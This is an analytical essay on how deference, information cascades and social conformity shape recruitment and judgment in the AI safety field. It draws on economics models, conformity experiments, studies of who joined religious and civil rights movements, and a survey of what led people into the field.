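When people defer to the same few thinkers, they also copy the same mistakes. *The problem of graceful deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of LessWrong's founding material and was among the first to argue that AI could cause human extinction. When people asked Benson-Tilsen in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he would explain how it might help people understand possible AI systems. He now wishes he had said he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, it seemed interesting, and he knew mathematics.

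Benson-Tilsen considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but thinks deferring to him led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI. Because so many people deferred on the same question, few explored the alternative.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, objected that several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious at the time, and said he had publicly argued against them. Dai also held Yudkowsky partly responsible for the deference, because Yudkowsky wrote so confidently and didn't discourage it. He added that people who were going to spend their careers on AI safety could have become experts on these questions first. Benson-Tilsen replied that any one of the questions could take a whole career, and that a young person starting out can't master them all.

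Benson-Tilsen seems right about someone in their first year, and Dai about someone in their fifth. Whoever was right about strategy, the episode matters for recruiting because the objections were already public. The field needed more people who would read Dai and Yudkowsky and decide for themselves who had the better argument, rather than a brilliant newcomer to discover the objections.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives a similar impression of his influence. It says that his post expressing near-certainty that everyone would soon die had a large effect on the community despite containing few substantial arguments, and that it is hard to imagine the same post having nearly as much effect if somebody else had written it. This is one reader's impression, and people may have had good reasons to take Yudkowsky seriously. But readers could hear the same prediction from many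 people and forget that they all got it from him.

Experience doesn't protect a community from errors like these. Shlegeris wrote that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Richard Ngo, who has also worked on AI safety, replied that on questions the movement gets systematically wrong, more time in it makes people's opinions worse, and they won't notice because everyone around them agrees.

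### How two people's evidence can decide for everyone

A group can agree on a false conclusion even if all its members reason well and none of them is famous. Economists call this an information cascade.

Four researchers, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan, have to choose between two research agendas. Each has done a private pilot study with a 70% chance of pointing to the better agenda. They choose in turn, and each can see what the people before them chose, but not what those people's studies found. Anyone who is otherwise undecided follows their own study.

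Ana has nothing else to go on, so she follows hers. If Ben's study agrees with her choice, he makes the same one. If it disagrees, the two studies cancel out, which leaves him undecided, so he follows his own. Carla can therefore work out what both studies found. If Ana and Ben chose the same agenda, then

odds that it is the better one = (0.7 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.3) = 49 / 9

or about 84%. Suppose Carla's own study points the other way. That reduces the odds to 7 to 3, so the agenda Ana and Ben chose still has a 70% chance of being better. Carla should copy them whatever her study found. Dan knows this, so her choice tells him nothing about her study, and he should copy too. So should the next thousand people.

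Ana and Ben are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they disagree, their studies cancel out, and the next two people start from the same position as Ana and Ben did. Eventually a pair agrees and everyone after them follows, choosing the worse agenda about 16% of the time (9 in 58). Adding more people doesn't lower that rate. If 25 researchers instead reported what their own studies had found and went with the majority, they would be right 98% of the time.

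Advice to defer can help each newcomer while harming the field. In the example, Carla raises her own chance of being right from 70% to 78% by taking account of Ana and Ben, and people much later in the line reach 84%. But each person who copies also hides a piece of evidence that the rest of the group could have used.

Real groups behave roughly like this. The philosopher Kevin Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) reviews laboratory versions of the game and reports that groups usually fail to make full use of their members' information. Some participants follow their own evidence when they should copy, which helps the people after them, and they will pay more for private evidence than it is worth to them. Others make the problem worse by treating the later choices in a cascade as new evidence. Very long cascades may also differ from what the theory predicts.

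Unlike players in these games, researchers can ask Ana and Ben what they found. A single very strong study could also outweigh everyone's earlier choices. Cascades in AI safety are therefore most likely where people can see others' decisions but not the reasons for them, for example when applicants notice which agendas attract the most fellows or which timelines their friends are planning around.

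### Deferring openly

Benson-Tilsen thinks people can keep most of the benefits of deference if they admit to it. When someone says "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X", a listener can argue with Yudkowsky's reasons, or check whether he believes X, instead of facing what sounds like a consensus. Benson-Tilsen's main current example is the belief that AGI is less than a decade away. He suspects that, even if the belief is true, fewer people have reached it independently than it appears. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* makes the same recommendation, and its author also circulated a survey asking people whom they defer to.

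*Tools for deferring gracefully*, a follow-up by Benson-Tilsen, offers more specific advice. People who repeat an idea should say where they heard it, so that listeners don't count one source several times. Someone who can't defend a position can name the person they trust on it and suggest debating that person instead. They can also say what would make them stop trusting that person, such as a run of confident predictions that turned out wrong. They can keep their own contribution separate from what they have borrowed, for example by saying "the experts whose writing makes sense to me think alignment is hard, but I haven't tried it myself".

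Benson-Tilsen blames some hidden deference on a common expectation in communities that like argument: anyone who disagrees should either debate the point or change their mind. Someone who has deferred can't honestly do either, so they may invent reasons. He recommends treating open deference as respectable, though less so than original work. Deferring openly might be difficult for newcomers applying for fellowships, since an applicant who says "I believe this because your director does" will probably make a worse impression than one who has memorised the director's arguments.

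The cascade shows that admitting to deference solves only part of the problem. Suppose Carla tells Dan that she is copying Ana and Ben. Dan now knows that three choices rest on two studies, but he should still copy, because Carla hasn't told him what her own study found. He would learn far more if she said, "I'm going with their agenda, but my study pointed the other way". If everyone shared their own finding as well as their choice, a group of 25 would recover from a bad start by Ana and Ben about 95% of the time. *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends this, advising people who adjust a probability to fit other people's views to share the unadjusted figure too. A writer in the discussion of *Broad Timelines* mentions stating probabilities fairly close to their own independent view to avoid deference cascades.

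Openness can make a community look more deferential than it is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for his AI forecasts, doubted that effective altruists defer more than the graduate and law students he had known. He thought they were just much more likely to say so. He still wanted most of them to defer less, especially about AI timelines. Another commenter replied that effective altruists defer a lot by their own standards. Both could be right, so a survey in which many people in AI safety admit to deferring won't show on its own that the field is more deferential than others.

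Open deference also doesn't produce new evidence. If Carla had never run a study, she would have no evidence to add. When everyone in a field honestly reports deferring to the same five people, the field still has only those five people's knowledge to draw on.

### Spreading people across research agendas

Even a field that agrees on which agenda is best shouldn't put everyone on it, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued about science in general in 1990. Suppose, for illustration, that ten researchers working on the more promising of two agendas would have a 60% chance of success, and eight would have a 57% chance, because the last two add little. The other two could work on the less promising agenda, with a 15% chance of success. If the agendas succeed or fail independently, splitting the group gives a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 60% if everyone works on the more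 promising one.

A researcher who asks only which agenda is best will always join the favourite. Kitcher suggested that ambition could correct this, because a researcher on a neglected approach shares the credit with fewer people. In the example, the eight people on the favourite share a 57% chance of success, or about 7.1% each, while the two on the neglected agenda share a 15% chance, or 7.5% each. But in AI safety, much of the credit comes as fellowships, grants and jobs. If the people who award these all defer to the same thinkers, researchers on the neglected agenda may get nothing for working on it.

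In Kitcher's argument, researchers can all agree on which approach is best, and some can still work on an alternative because somebody ought to. Recruits can also spread across different approaches by deferring to different people. A student who follows an unfashionable mentor helps keep that mentor's agenda going as well as an independent thinker would, but is less likely to notice if the agenda stops making sense.

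### When less communication helps

Sharing fewer results can also keep a neglected option alive. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) begins with an example in which four medical researchers compare a new treatment with an old one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the two most optimistic researchers try it. The new treatment is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which would happen 16% of the time. When all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 46%. All four then use the old treatment, which teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 56%, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

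Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed quickly but were more likely to settle on the worse option. Groups arranged in a ring, in which each member saw only two neighbours' results, took much longer and were right more often. A run of unlucky results could mislead one part of the ring while the rest kept testing.

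*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a much wider range of numbers and found that this benefit appears only when the problem is hard. Zollman had compared a 50% success rate with 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, raising the better rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% it disappeared. Larger groups also gained less from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group 99.1% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected group.

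Some parts of AI safety probably are hard in this sense. Few people work on any one question, experiments may be weak evidence about future systems, and rival agendas are difficult to compare. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which model. They also point out that restricting information is odd when good data are already scarce. They recommend requiring more evidence before treating a question as settled, and having some researchers keep testing unpopular options. Those researchers can still read everything their colleagues publish.

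More communication would have helped in the cascade, where Ana and Ben's followers went wrong because they saw choices without the evidence behind them. Zollman's medical researchers had a different problem, since they shared all their evidence but then stopped collecting more. A field can avoid both problems if people publish what they find and some of them keep testing options that currently look worse. Questioners are well suited to testing those options because they are already reluctant to drop an objection just because most people have.

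### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Simulations can't show whether real scientists hold back because of a dominant figure. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for evidence in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They compared what happened in the subfields of 452 eminent researchers who died while still active with what happened in similar subfields whose leading scientists lived.

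After a star scientist's early death, the star's former collaborators published much less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The timing of an early death has little to do with how promising a subfield is, so this is fairly good evidence that the star's presence had kept some outsiders away.

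It is weaker evidence about deference. Outsiders may have stayed away because they respected the star's opinion, expected hostile reviewers, or didn't want to compete with someone so good. They also entered less often when the star's collaborators were a close-knit group or had influence over funding and journals, which fits gatekeeping at least as well as deference. AI safety is younger than most of these subfields and is attracting many newcomers, so it probably doesn't have too few entrants. The more relevant risk is that newcomers enter through programmes whose leaders share a view, and so don't bring the different ideas that made the outsiders' papers valuable.

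### Which roles need independent judgment

Shlegeris wanted researchers to understand how their work was supposed to help, but he didn't want people in operations to feel bad about having weaker views on AI. That division seems right. An event organiser who trusts the field's opinion about timelines does no harm, because nobody will treat the organiser's agreement as extra evidence. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* added that researchers who hope to make new discoveries should be especially reluctant to defer on the subject they plan to specialise in. They can still defer about what is worth investigating, by looking into a colleague's surprising view without adopting it.

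The table applies these ideas to common roles in AI safety. The divisions are rough.

| Role | Can mostly take on trust | Needs to judge for themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations staff, engineers on someone else's project | The choice of agenda | Whether their own work does what the project needs |
| New research fellows | The agenda, for a first project | Which steps in the case for it they haven't checked |
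| Organisers of introductory courses | Answers to technical objections | Whether an objection has really received an answer |
| Experienced researchers | Facts outside their speciality | Their own subject, and how their work would reduce the risk |
| Grantmakers and people who select fellows | Technical details | Which agendas and which critics deserve support |

Grantmakers probably need independence most, because their errors affect everyone who depends on them for money. If they defer to whoever already has the most followers, popular agendas will attract funding that makes them even more popular. *Dangers of deference* also warns that funding based on deference attracts hype and fraud, since anyone seeking money only has to win over the few people everyone else trusts.

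Course organisers don't need an original view of alignment. They can defer to a specialist on how to answer an objection like Alice's, as long as they can tell that the objection deserves an answer.

People also change roles quickly in a field growing this fast. Someone who joined a mentored programme two years ago and sensibly deferred to the mentor may now be mentoring others or choosing the next fellows. A programme that selects people who will be helpful on someone else's project may therefore also be selecting the field's future grantmakers, without testing whether they can disagree.

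## Experiments on conformity and studies of who joins high-pressure movements

Psychologists have spent more than seventy years studying how groups affect what their members say, and sociologists have studied who joins demanding churches and political campaigns. The subjects of the studies described here were students judging the lengths of lines, scouts choosing a campsite, guests at religious workshops and civil rights volunteers. None were AI safety recruits, so the findings apply to a reading group or a retreat only by analogy. But most of these researchers compared people who faced pressure with people who didn't, or people who joined with people who stayed away, while the argument about Alice and Bob isn't based on any such comparison.

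### What people say when everyone else agrees

Solomon Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, put one student at a time in a group of strangers and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The strangers were secretly working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The right answer was easy to see, but the 123 students followed the group on 36.8% of those trials. Asch was as interested in independence as in yielding. According to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, about three-quarters of the students went along at least once and about a quarter never did.

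In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people from the University of Bern campus. Each participant sat fifth in a row of six, and the other five followed a script. When the group answered correctly, participants almost never made a mistake. About half of the participants, chosen at random, earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. When the group answered wrongly, the paid participants copied its answer 25% of the time, compared with 33% for the unpaid participants.

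Franzen and Mader then asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, and randomly varied which answers the group gave. 72% of participants said trade unions should have more power when the group said so, compared with 29% when the group said they shouldn't. Over the five questions, an average of 54% said yes after the group had said yes, and 16% after it had said no. This gap of 38 percentage points overstates the effect of one group, because it combines pushes in opposite directions. Nobody answered alone for comparison, but if both pushes were equally strong, each moved answers by about 19 points.

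Franzen and Mader point out that the participants might rarely have thought about these questions before. In that respect they resemble newcomers to AI risk, who often have no settled opinion.

Most people who yielded in the line task don't seem to have changed their minds. Simply Psychology says they knew the group was wrong and went along mainly to avoid standing out. Doubters in a reading group could likewise sound convinced. An organiser could check by asking for a show of hands on a claim and then holding an anonymous vote on it. Researchers have usually had some participants answer in public and others in private, but *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* argues that comparing each person's own public and private answers is more sensitive, because people differ so much.

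When one other person broke with the majority in Asch's experiments, conformity fell by about 80%, which would take it from over a third of answers to about 7%. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that one person who challenges the majority frees others to disagree with it, even if the challenger is also wrong.

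So a reading group that loses Alice may also lose the objections of quieter members who would have spoken up after her. Under the earlier model's invented figures, if organisers formed groups of ten at random from the people who stayed, about 36% of the groups from the conversion-driven course would contain no questioner, compared with 5% from the slower course. Anyone with a private doubt in a group without a questioner would face apparent unanimity, as Asch's students did.

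### Hard questions with high stakes

Recruiters who stress urgency tell newcomers that the question in front of them matters enormously. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment in which Baron, Vandello and Brunsman found that making a correct answer more important can reduce or increase conformity, depending on how hard the question is. Their 90 participants had to identify a man they had seen, after two people working for the experimenters had given the same wrong answer. Some participants could win $20 for being among the most accurate. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard.

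The groups in this experiment were small, and other studies of incentives have given conflicting results. But the pattern makes sense. Someone who cares about the answer and can't work it out has good reason to consider what other people think, and agreement between two strangers is some evidence. Whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is a very hard question, so raising the stakes may well make newcomers defer more. That isn't necessarily a mistake, but it becomes one if they count the agreement of ten people who have all read the same introductory material as ten separate judgments.

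Members of a reading group also talk to each other, unlike participants in the line task. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) asked 58 people about a local political issue, then had some of them discuss it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. The others received written information that contradicted their opinion. In the discussion groups 38% changed their minds, compared with 8% of those who only read. The study was small, and social pressure may not account for the whole gap, since a good talker may explain an argument better than a handout does. Still, the result suggests that a weekly discussion can move people much more than the same arguments would on paper.

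### Dissent close to a deadline

Time pressure also affects how groups treat dissenters. Kruglanski and Webster (1991) studied groups of Israeli scouts who had to agree on the location of a camp. In each group, one member had secretly agreed to argue for a site the others didn't want. The other scouts thought worse of this person when the disagreement came close to the deadline than when it came early. Loud noise had a similar effect in the laboratory. Kruglanski and Webster proposed that time pressure and noise both make people want a definite answer, and a dissenter keeps the group from reaching one.

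A weekend retreat also has a deadline. If the organisers hope that participants will leave with new career plans, a doubt that seemed interesting on Friday evening may seem obstructive by Sunday morning. People who expect AGI within a few years have a more distant deadline, but they may be impatient with a questioner for the same reason the scouts were.

Unlike the scouts, a reading group doesn't have to reach a joint decision. Ten people can finish an eight-week course with ten different estimates of the risk, and the disagreement causes no practical problem. Organisers can remove much of the pressure to conform by not asking the group to agree on anything. This is harder when a research team has to choose its agenda or a committee has to choose its fellows.

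Matz and Wood (2005), in *Cognitive dissonance in groups*, found that students who believed the rest of their group disagreed with them felt more uncomfortable than students in a group that agreed. In another of their studies, people relieved this discomfort by persuading the others, changing their own position, or joining a group that shared their view.

A newcomer who doubts the case for AI risk and can't persuade the facilitators can still conform or leave, and either choice makes the group more uniform. In later experiments, dissenters who met an angry response from the majority tended to leave if they had another group to go to and to conform if they didn't. If that holds for student groups, the doubters who leave will tend to be those with other friends and good offers elsewhere, such as a strong machine learning student whom several laboratories would like to hire. A lonely student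 with the same doubts would be more likely to stay and stop mentioning them.

### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

A group that has no doubters left can ask someone to play devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which Nemeth tested how well this works. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments attributed to three other people, which the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high award. When the third person dissented, the participant believed either that this was the dissenter's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases.

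Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated people's own thoughts from paraphrases of what others had said. The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their existing opinion, whereas sincere dissent led them to consider the question more broadly. In a second experiment, Nemeth and colleagues compared people's solutions and tried several kinds of devil's advocate, including one whose real opinion the group knew. The sincere dissenter produced better results than any of the devil's advocates.

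According to Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth's reason is that people can't really argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree. An assigned sceptic has no view to defend and can drop the objection as soon as the exercise is over.

Discussion groups often have participants argue against the week's reading. Nemeth's results suggest that this could make participants more confident without making them better informed, since they feel they have considered the other side. An invited speaker who thinks the case for AI risk is weak would probably do more good. But Nemeth measured how people thought, and a compensation award has no correct answer, so these experiments don't show whether sincere dissent makes a group more accurate. An assigned advocate may also be useful for presenting unfamiliar objections, which are worth hearing even from someone who doesn't believe them. Everyone in Nemeth's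 experiment had the same facts about the case, but newcomers to AI safety may never have heard the best objections.

### Who joined the Unification Church

In the 1970s, educated young people were giving up their careers to sell flowers for the Unification Church, a new religion whose members outsiders called Moonies. Many people in Britain and America thought the Church brainwashed them. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), the sociologist Eileen Barker describes how she tested this. Throughout 1979 she tracked more than 1,000 people who had signed up for the Church's live-in workshops around London, and compared those who joined with those who didn't.

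The pressure was far greater than in an ordinary reading group. In *In God's Name*, Barker says the workshops cut guests off from the outside world and gave them little chance to talk among themselves without a member present. Members were likely to accompany them even to the bathroom. Sexton (1984), reviewing Barker's book about the study in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, says members also showered guests with affection and kept important facts about the Church from them. In America, 18% of members said they hadn't known which church they were joining until after they had joined.

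Even so, 90% of the guests didn't join, and most of those who joined had left voluntarily within two years. Sexton reports that about 4% of the guests were full-time members after two years. Barker notes that an American study of 104 potential recruits found similar results.

Barker rightly took this as proof that people could resist the workshops and that their effects could be reversed. Critics replied that 4% is remarkably high for a single weekend, and compared it with the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, where about 1% of the audience came forward and then went home to their ordinary jobs. The critics have a point, because a recruiting method can be powerful even if it fails with most people. Nobody assigned guests at random to a gentler workshop, so Barker's study can't show how many of the 4% would have joined without the pressure.

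Barker's comparison of joiners with a control group bears more directly on selection. The control group was of similar age and background but had nothing to do with the Church. The joiners didn't stand out as more suggestible than this group, though they should have if pressure selects for suggestible people. Barker found that converts were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and were often looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. Sexton adds that British members resembled the British control group more than they resembled Moonies from other countries.

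One difference Barker found supports part of Hawking's story. She asked people what their ideal in life had been when they met the Church (or, for the control group, at a similar point). The answer that best separated members from the others was that they had wanted "something" but did not know what. Many members had also been through a period of low confidence and well-being. This is close to the description of Bob. Barker's joiners lacked a direction more often than other people did, but she found no clear sign that they were easier to influence.

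Barker suggests that the Church attracted achievement-minded young people partly by giving them achievements they could count, such as money raised and people brought to a centre. Once members accepted that these numbers led to the Kingdom of Heaven, it was rational to work long hours to increase them. A student group organiser who counts highly engaged members is in a similar position. The assumption that raising the number advances the goal most needs checking, but success at raising the number gives the organiser no reason to check it.

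Other evidence is mostly consistent with Barker's findings. In *Religious Movements* (1986), a review of the research, she reports that psychological tests had produced little evidence that converts to new religions were unusually weak or abnormal, although some clinical psychologists strongly disputed those results. She also complained that few researchers used control groups. Researchers said that young people joined to find a family, to get away from one, or out of idealism, boredom or rebellion, and Barker remarked that a reader of this literature might wonder why all young adults weren't members. Explanations of why people join AI safety have the same problem unless they compare those who join with those who don't.

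### Who went to Mississippi

In the summer of 1964, civil rights organisations brought hundreds of mostly white northern students to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. Three workers on the project, called Freedom Summer, were murdered at the start. The sociologist Doug McAdam later found the application forms of 720 people who went and 241 who applied but didn't go. The forms are unusually good evidence because applicants filled them in beforehand, so the events of the summer couldn't have affected their answers.

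The two groups were alike in many ways, including their support for the cause. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other people who were going. McAdam concluded that shared values made people willing to take part, while experience and friends got them to act.

Someone who drops out of a demanding project may therefore believe in it as much as those who stay. The organisers of the MIT reading groups suggested that they lost more people than Harvard's groups partly because fewer friends took part together, and McAdam's data make that more plausible. Neither critics nor organisers can tell how convincing people found the arguments just from whether they kept attending.

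Recruiting through friends could still reduce independent judgment, even if it doesn't select for deferential people. If people with close friends in a group are the most likely to stay, those who stay will be the ones with the most to lose by disagreeing, since a doubter may have to contradict a housemate.

McAdam also traced 212 of the volunteers and 118 of the people who had stayed home, and asked what had happened to them since. According to Solidarities' *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, his main argument was that the summer radicalised those who went, and they played an important part in the student activism that followed. Since the two groups started out similar in most respects, much of the later difference probably came from the summer itself. But the volunteers already had more activist friends and experience, which would have kept some of them involved anyway.

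The volunteers didn't become obedient in general. Mario Savio spent that summer in Mississippi and in the autumn led students at Berkeley in a mass protest against the university's rules on political speech. A movement can attract people who defy a university, a state government and their own parents. That defiance doesn't show whether the volunteers would also have questioned the movement itself, and AI safety's image of itself as independent-minded has the same gap. Many of its members have rejected conventional opinion about AI, which takes some independence, but they may have done so alongside friends who had all rejected it too.

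### What a costly demand selects for

The economist Laurence Iannaccone asked why strict churches often do better than relaxed ones, when asking less of people would seem to attract more of them. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) summarises his answer. Everyone in a church benefits from the singing, company and help that other members provide, so some people enjoy these without doing their share. A church can't easily measure devotion, but it can impose rules about dress, diet or drinking that are worth following only for people who value the church a great deal. The free-riders leave, and the remaining members contribute more on average.

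Even a pointless rule could help a church's committed members, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 committed members each give the church ten hours a week and 50 casual members each give two, so the average is six. A committed member gets a benefit equal to the average, 6, and a casual member gets a quarter of that, 1.5. The church then bans dancing, which lowers everybody's benefit by 3. Casual members would now be better off leaving, so they do, and the average rises to ten. Each committed member now gets 10 − 3 = 7, more than the original 6. The casual members have no reason to come back, since they would gain a quarter of ten, or 2.5, and lose 3 to the ban.

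Iannaccone applied the theory to communes, political parties and work groups as well as churches. By this standard, an introductory course with free dinner and no homework demands very little. A career change demands much more, and organisers who want one will tend to keep the people who care most, which benefits a small field with a lot of work to do.

The screen selects for commitment, and a committed person may or may not defer. Bob would make the sacrifice because he wants somewhere to belong, and a researcher who has studied the problem for two years would make it because she has concluded that it is urgent. But people with doubts are less likely to commit. Suppose a student who changes careers gives up something worth 3 to her, and gains 10 if the field's work really reduces the risk and nothing if it doesn't. She should switch only if she thinks the chance that the work helps is above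 30%. A student who accepts the usual arguments and puts the chance at 80% will switch, while one who is equally concerned about AI but puts it at 25% because she has noticed problems with the current research will do something else. Demanding a large sacrifice can therefore remove doubters even if it has no effect on how suggestible the members are.

A critic can also look like a free-rider. Someone who comes to the meetings, eats the dinner, spends an hour raising objections and declines to change career is using the group's time without adding to its recruitment numbers. An organiser who tries to remove free-riders will probably remove some critics too, though their objections may have been the most useful thing anyone contributed.

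### Why pressure can work without selecting the suggestible

Students in Asch's experiment gave way about a third of the time to strangers who did nothing but state their answers. The guests in Barker's study spent a weekend under much greater pressure from the Church, yet nine in ten went home unconverted. Those who did join weren't clearly more suggestible than anyone else. Both of Barker's findings seem odd if groups have so much influence over what people say.

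Part of the explanation is that agreeing aloud is a much smaller commitment than joining a church. Richardson (1993), in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, points out that the early research on Chinese and Korean prison camps had also found that captors could often change how prisoners behaved for a while but seldom achieved more. Many of Barker's guests may have agreed aloud until Sunday and then gone back to friends who thought the whole thing absurd.

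An AI safety recruit often doesn't go back in this way. Someone who moves from a retreat to a fellowship, a shared office and then a job keeps the same people around them, and pressure that would have worn off in a week can continue for years. Barker describes an extreme case of this in "Amy", an educated young woman with a strong social conscience who joined a different movement after taking yoga classes and later went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. When Amy expressed doubts, the movement told her not to intellectualise. Barker writes that Amy found it hard to check what was true once all her peers seemed to agree, and compares this with Asch's experiments. No student reading group is nearly as extreme as that movement, and Amy is only one person. But nothing in Barker's account suggests that she was especially suggestible when she joined, and most of the pressure came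 afterwards.

Another possibility is that suggestibility isn't much of a trait, in which case recruiting has little to select for. Franzen and Mader tested their participants for intelligence, self-esteem, need for approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness to experience was clearly related to how often people conformed, and Franzen and Mader measured it with just two questions and say the result needs replicating. An ally or a small payment made a much bigger difference. On this view, almost anyone would behave like Bob in the wrong group.

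That goes too far, because people do differ. Asch's students faced a wrong majority twelve times each. If every student had yielded at the average rate of 36.8% on each trial, the chance of holding out all twelve times would have been 0.632¹², or about 0.4%. About a quarter of the students held out. So something made some students much more independent than others, at least during the experiment, and the usual questionnaires don't seem to measure it.

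This weakens Barker's finding, because if good personality tests can't identify people who have just conformed in front of an experimenter, interviews and questionnaires could easily have missed the same quality in converts. Her study is good evidence that joiners aren't visibly weak or gullible, but much weaker evidence that the Church didn't select for conformity. A better test would measure behaviour directly. Researchers would ask everyone who applies to a course to make some judgments before and after seeing other people's answers, then check whether those who changed their answers most were more likely to still be attending in week eight.

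Richardson adds that recruits are active, and that many look for groups to try, bargain over what they will do, and sometimes change the group they join. Barker also noticed this, reporting that by the mid-1980s several members of the Unification Church were openly circulating critical newsletters, and that much of the discontent came from the second level of its leadership. People who had accepted the church's claims after a weekend were now arguing with it, so someone who accepts a group's claims quickly can evidently come to question them later, though it may take ten years.

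### From lines and churches to an argument about AI

The line task probably exaggerates how irrational conformity is. A student who gives the wrong line has ignored clear evidence, but one who moves from a 2% to a 10% estimate of extinction after talking to five researchers may be responding sensibly to people who know more. The 33% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many people in a reading group agree for bad reasons. The finding that people often keep quiet about a disagreement does carry over, because the reasons for keeping quiet are at least as strong when nobody can prove who is right.

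Familiarity could increase or reduce conformity. The participants in Asch's experiments and in Franzen and Mader's didn't know the rest of their group. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a Bosnian study in which political science students conformed more to a majority from their own group than to outsiders, but Franzen and Mader suggest that disagreement may be easier among friends. Both effects are easy to imagine in AI safety, where close friends might enjoy a long argument about timelines but find it awkward if one of them said that the whole field was a mistake.

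Technical training may not protect people much from conformity. Franzen and Mader found no clear relationship between intelligence and conformity overall. More intelligent men conformed somewhat less, but the difference between men and women could have been due to chance. Their participants were university students, so the intelligence of AI safety recruits isn't a good reason to ignore the results. Training might still help someone see that a particular claim about neural networks is false. That would make the question easier for them, and Baron and colleagues found that people who cared about getting an easy question right conformed less. The same training may not help with a question about Chinese industrial policy.

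AI safety groups differ from the Unification Church most in their members' access to other opinions. The Church depended on controlling what guests heard for a weekend. A student in an AI safety group can go home, find a dozen published criticisms of the week's reading, and bring them to the next meeting. Asch's students also lacked that opportunity, because they had to answer within seconds. A weekly course is therefore poorly suited to producing the kind of conformity these researchers studied, provided that participants use the time between meetings and facilitators welcome what they bring back. The analogy is closer for retreats, where people have less time alone and are often choosing a career.

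## Surveys of what influences people in AI safety and how much they defer

Evidence about church guests and civil rights volunteers can only suggest how AI safety recruits behave. Several organisations have surveyed people in and around the field about what led them there, whose forecasts they rely on, what they believe and their personalities. Nearly everyone who answered had joined and stayed, so almost all of these surveys would miss a student like Alice, who came to one session and left unimpressed.

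### What brought people into the field

In 2023 Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the recruiting, surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them in detail how they came to this work. They included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published in March 2026, reports some of the results. Respondents listed the four influences that had mattered most to their careers. The question was open-ended, and some people gave answers like "my partner", but 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that the funder's capacity-building team was supporting.

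| Influence | People who listed it | Share of 329 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The grantmaker who wrote the post cautioned that staff found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves, and that respondents knew who was asking, which may have brought the funder's own grants to mind. How respondents were found could change the results a lot. Suppose half of them came through field-building organisations, and 80% of that half listed a funded programme, compared with 40% of the others. The survey would then find that 60% of respondents listed one. If only a tenth of the field had ties to such organisations,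 the figure for the whole field would be 44%.

The answers are also old. They mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, when more people reached AI safety through effective altruism and MATS was still new. Fellowships like MATS would probably rank much higher in a survey of the thousands of people now passing through them. Open Philanthropy had a similar problem with its 2020 survey. Eli Rose, who worked on it, wanted people whose influences were recent, but Open Philanthropy later found that many respondents had been influenced before mid-2017.

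Still, the figures are decent evidence that organised recruiting changes careers, though not that it makes people defer. A student who joins a university group, reads both sides for a year and ends up convinced will list the group among her top four influences, and so will a student who joined for the social life and picked up everyone's opinions. Both are counted the same way, and the career stories that accompany the survey often mention friendship and argument together.

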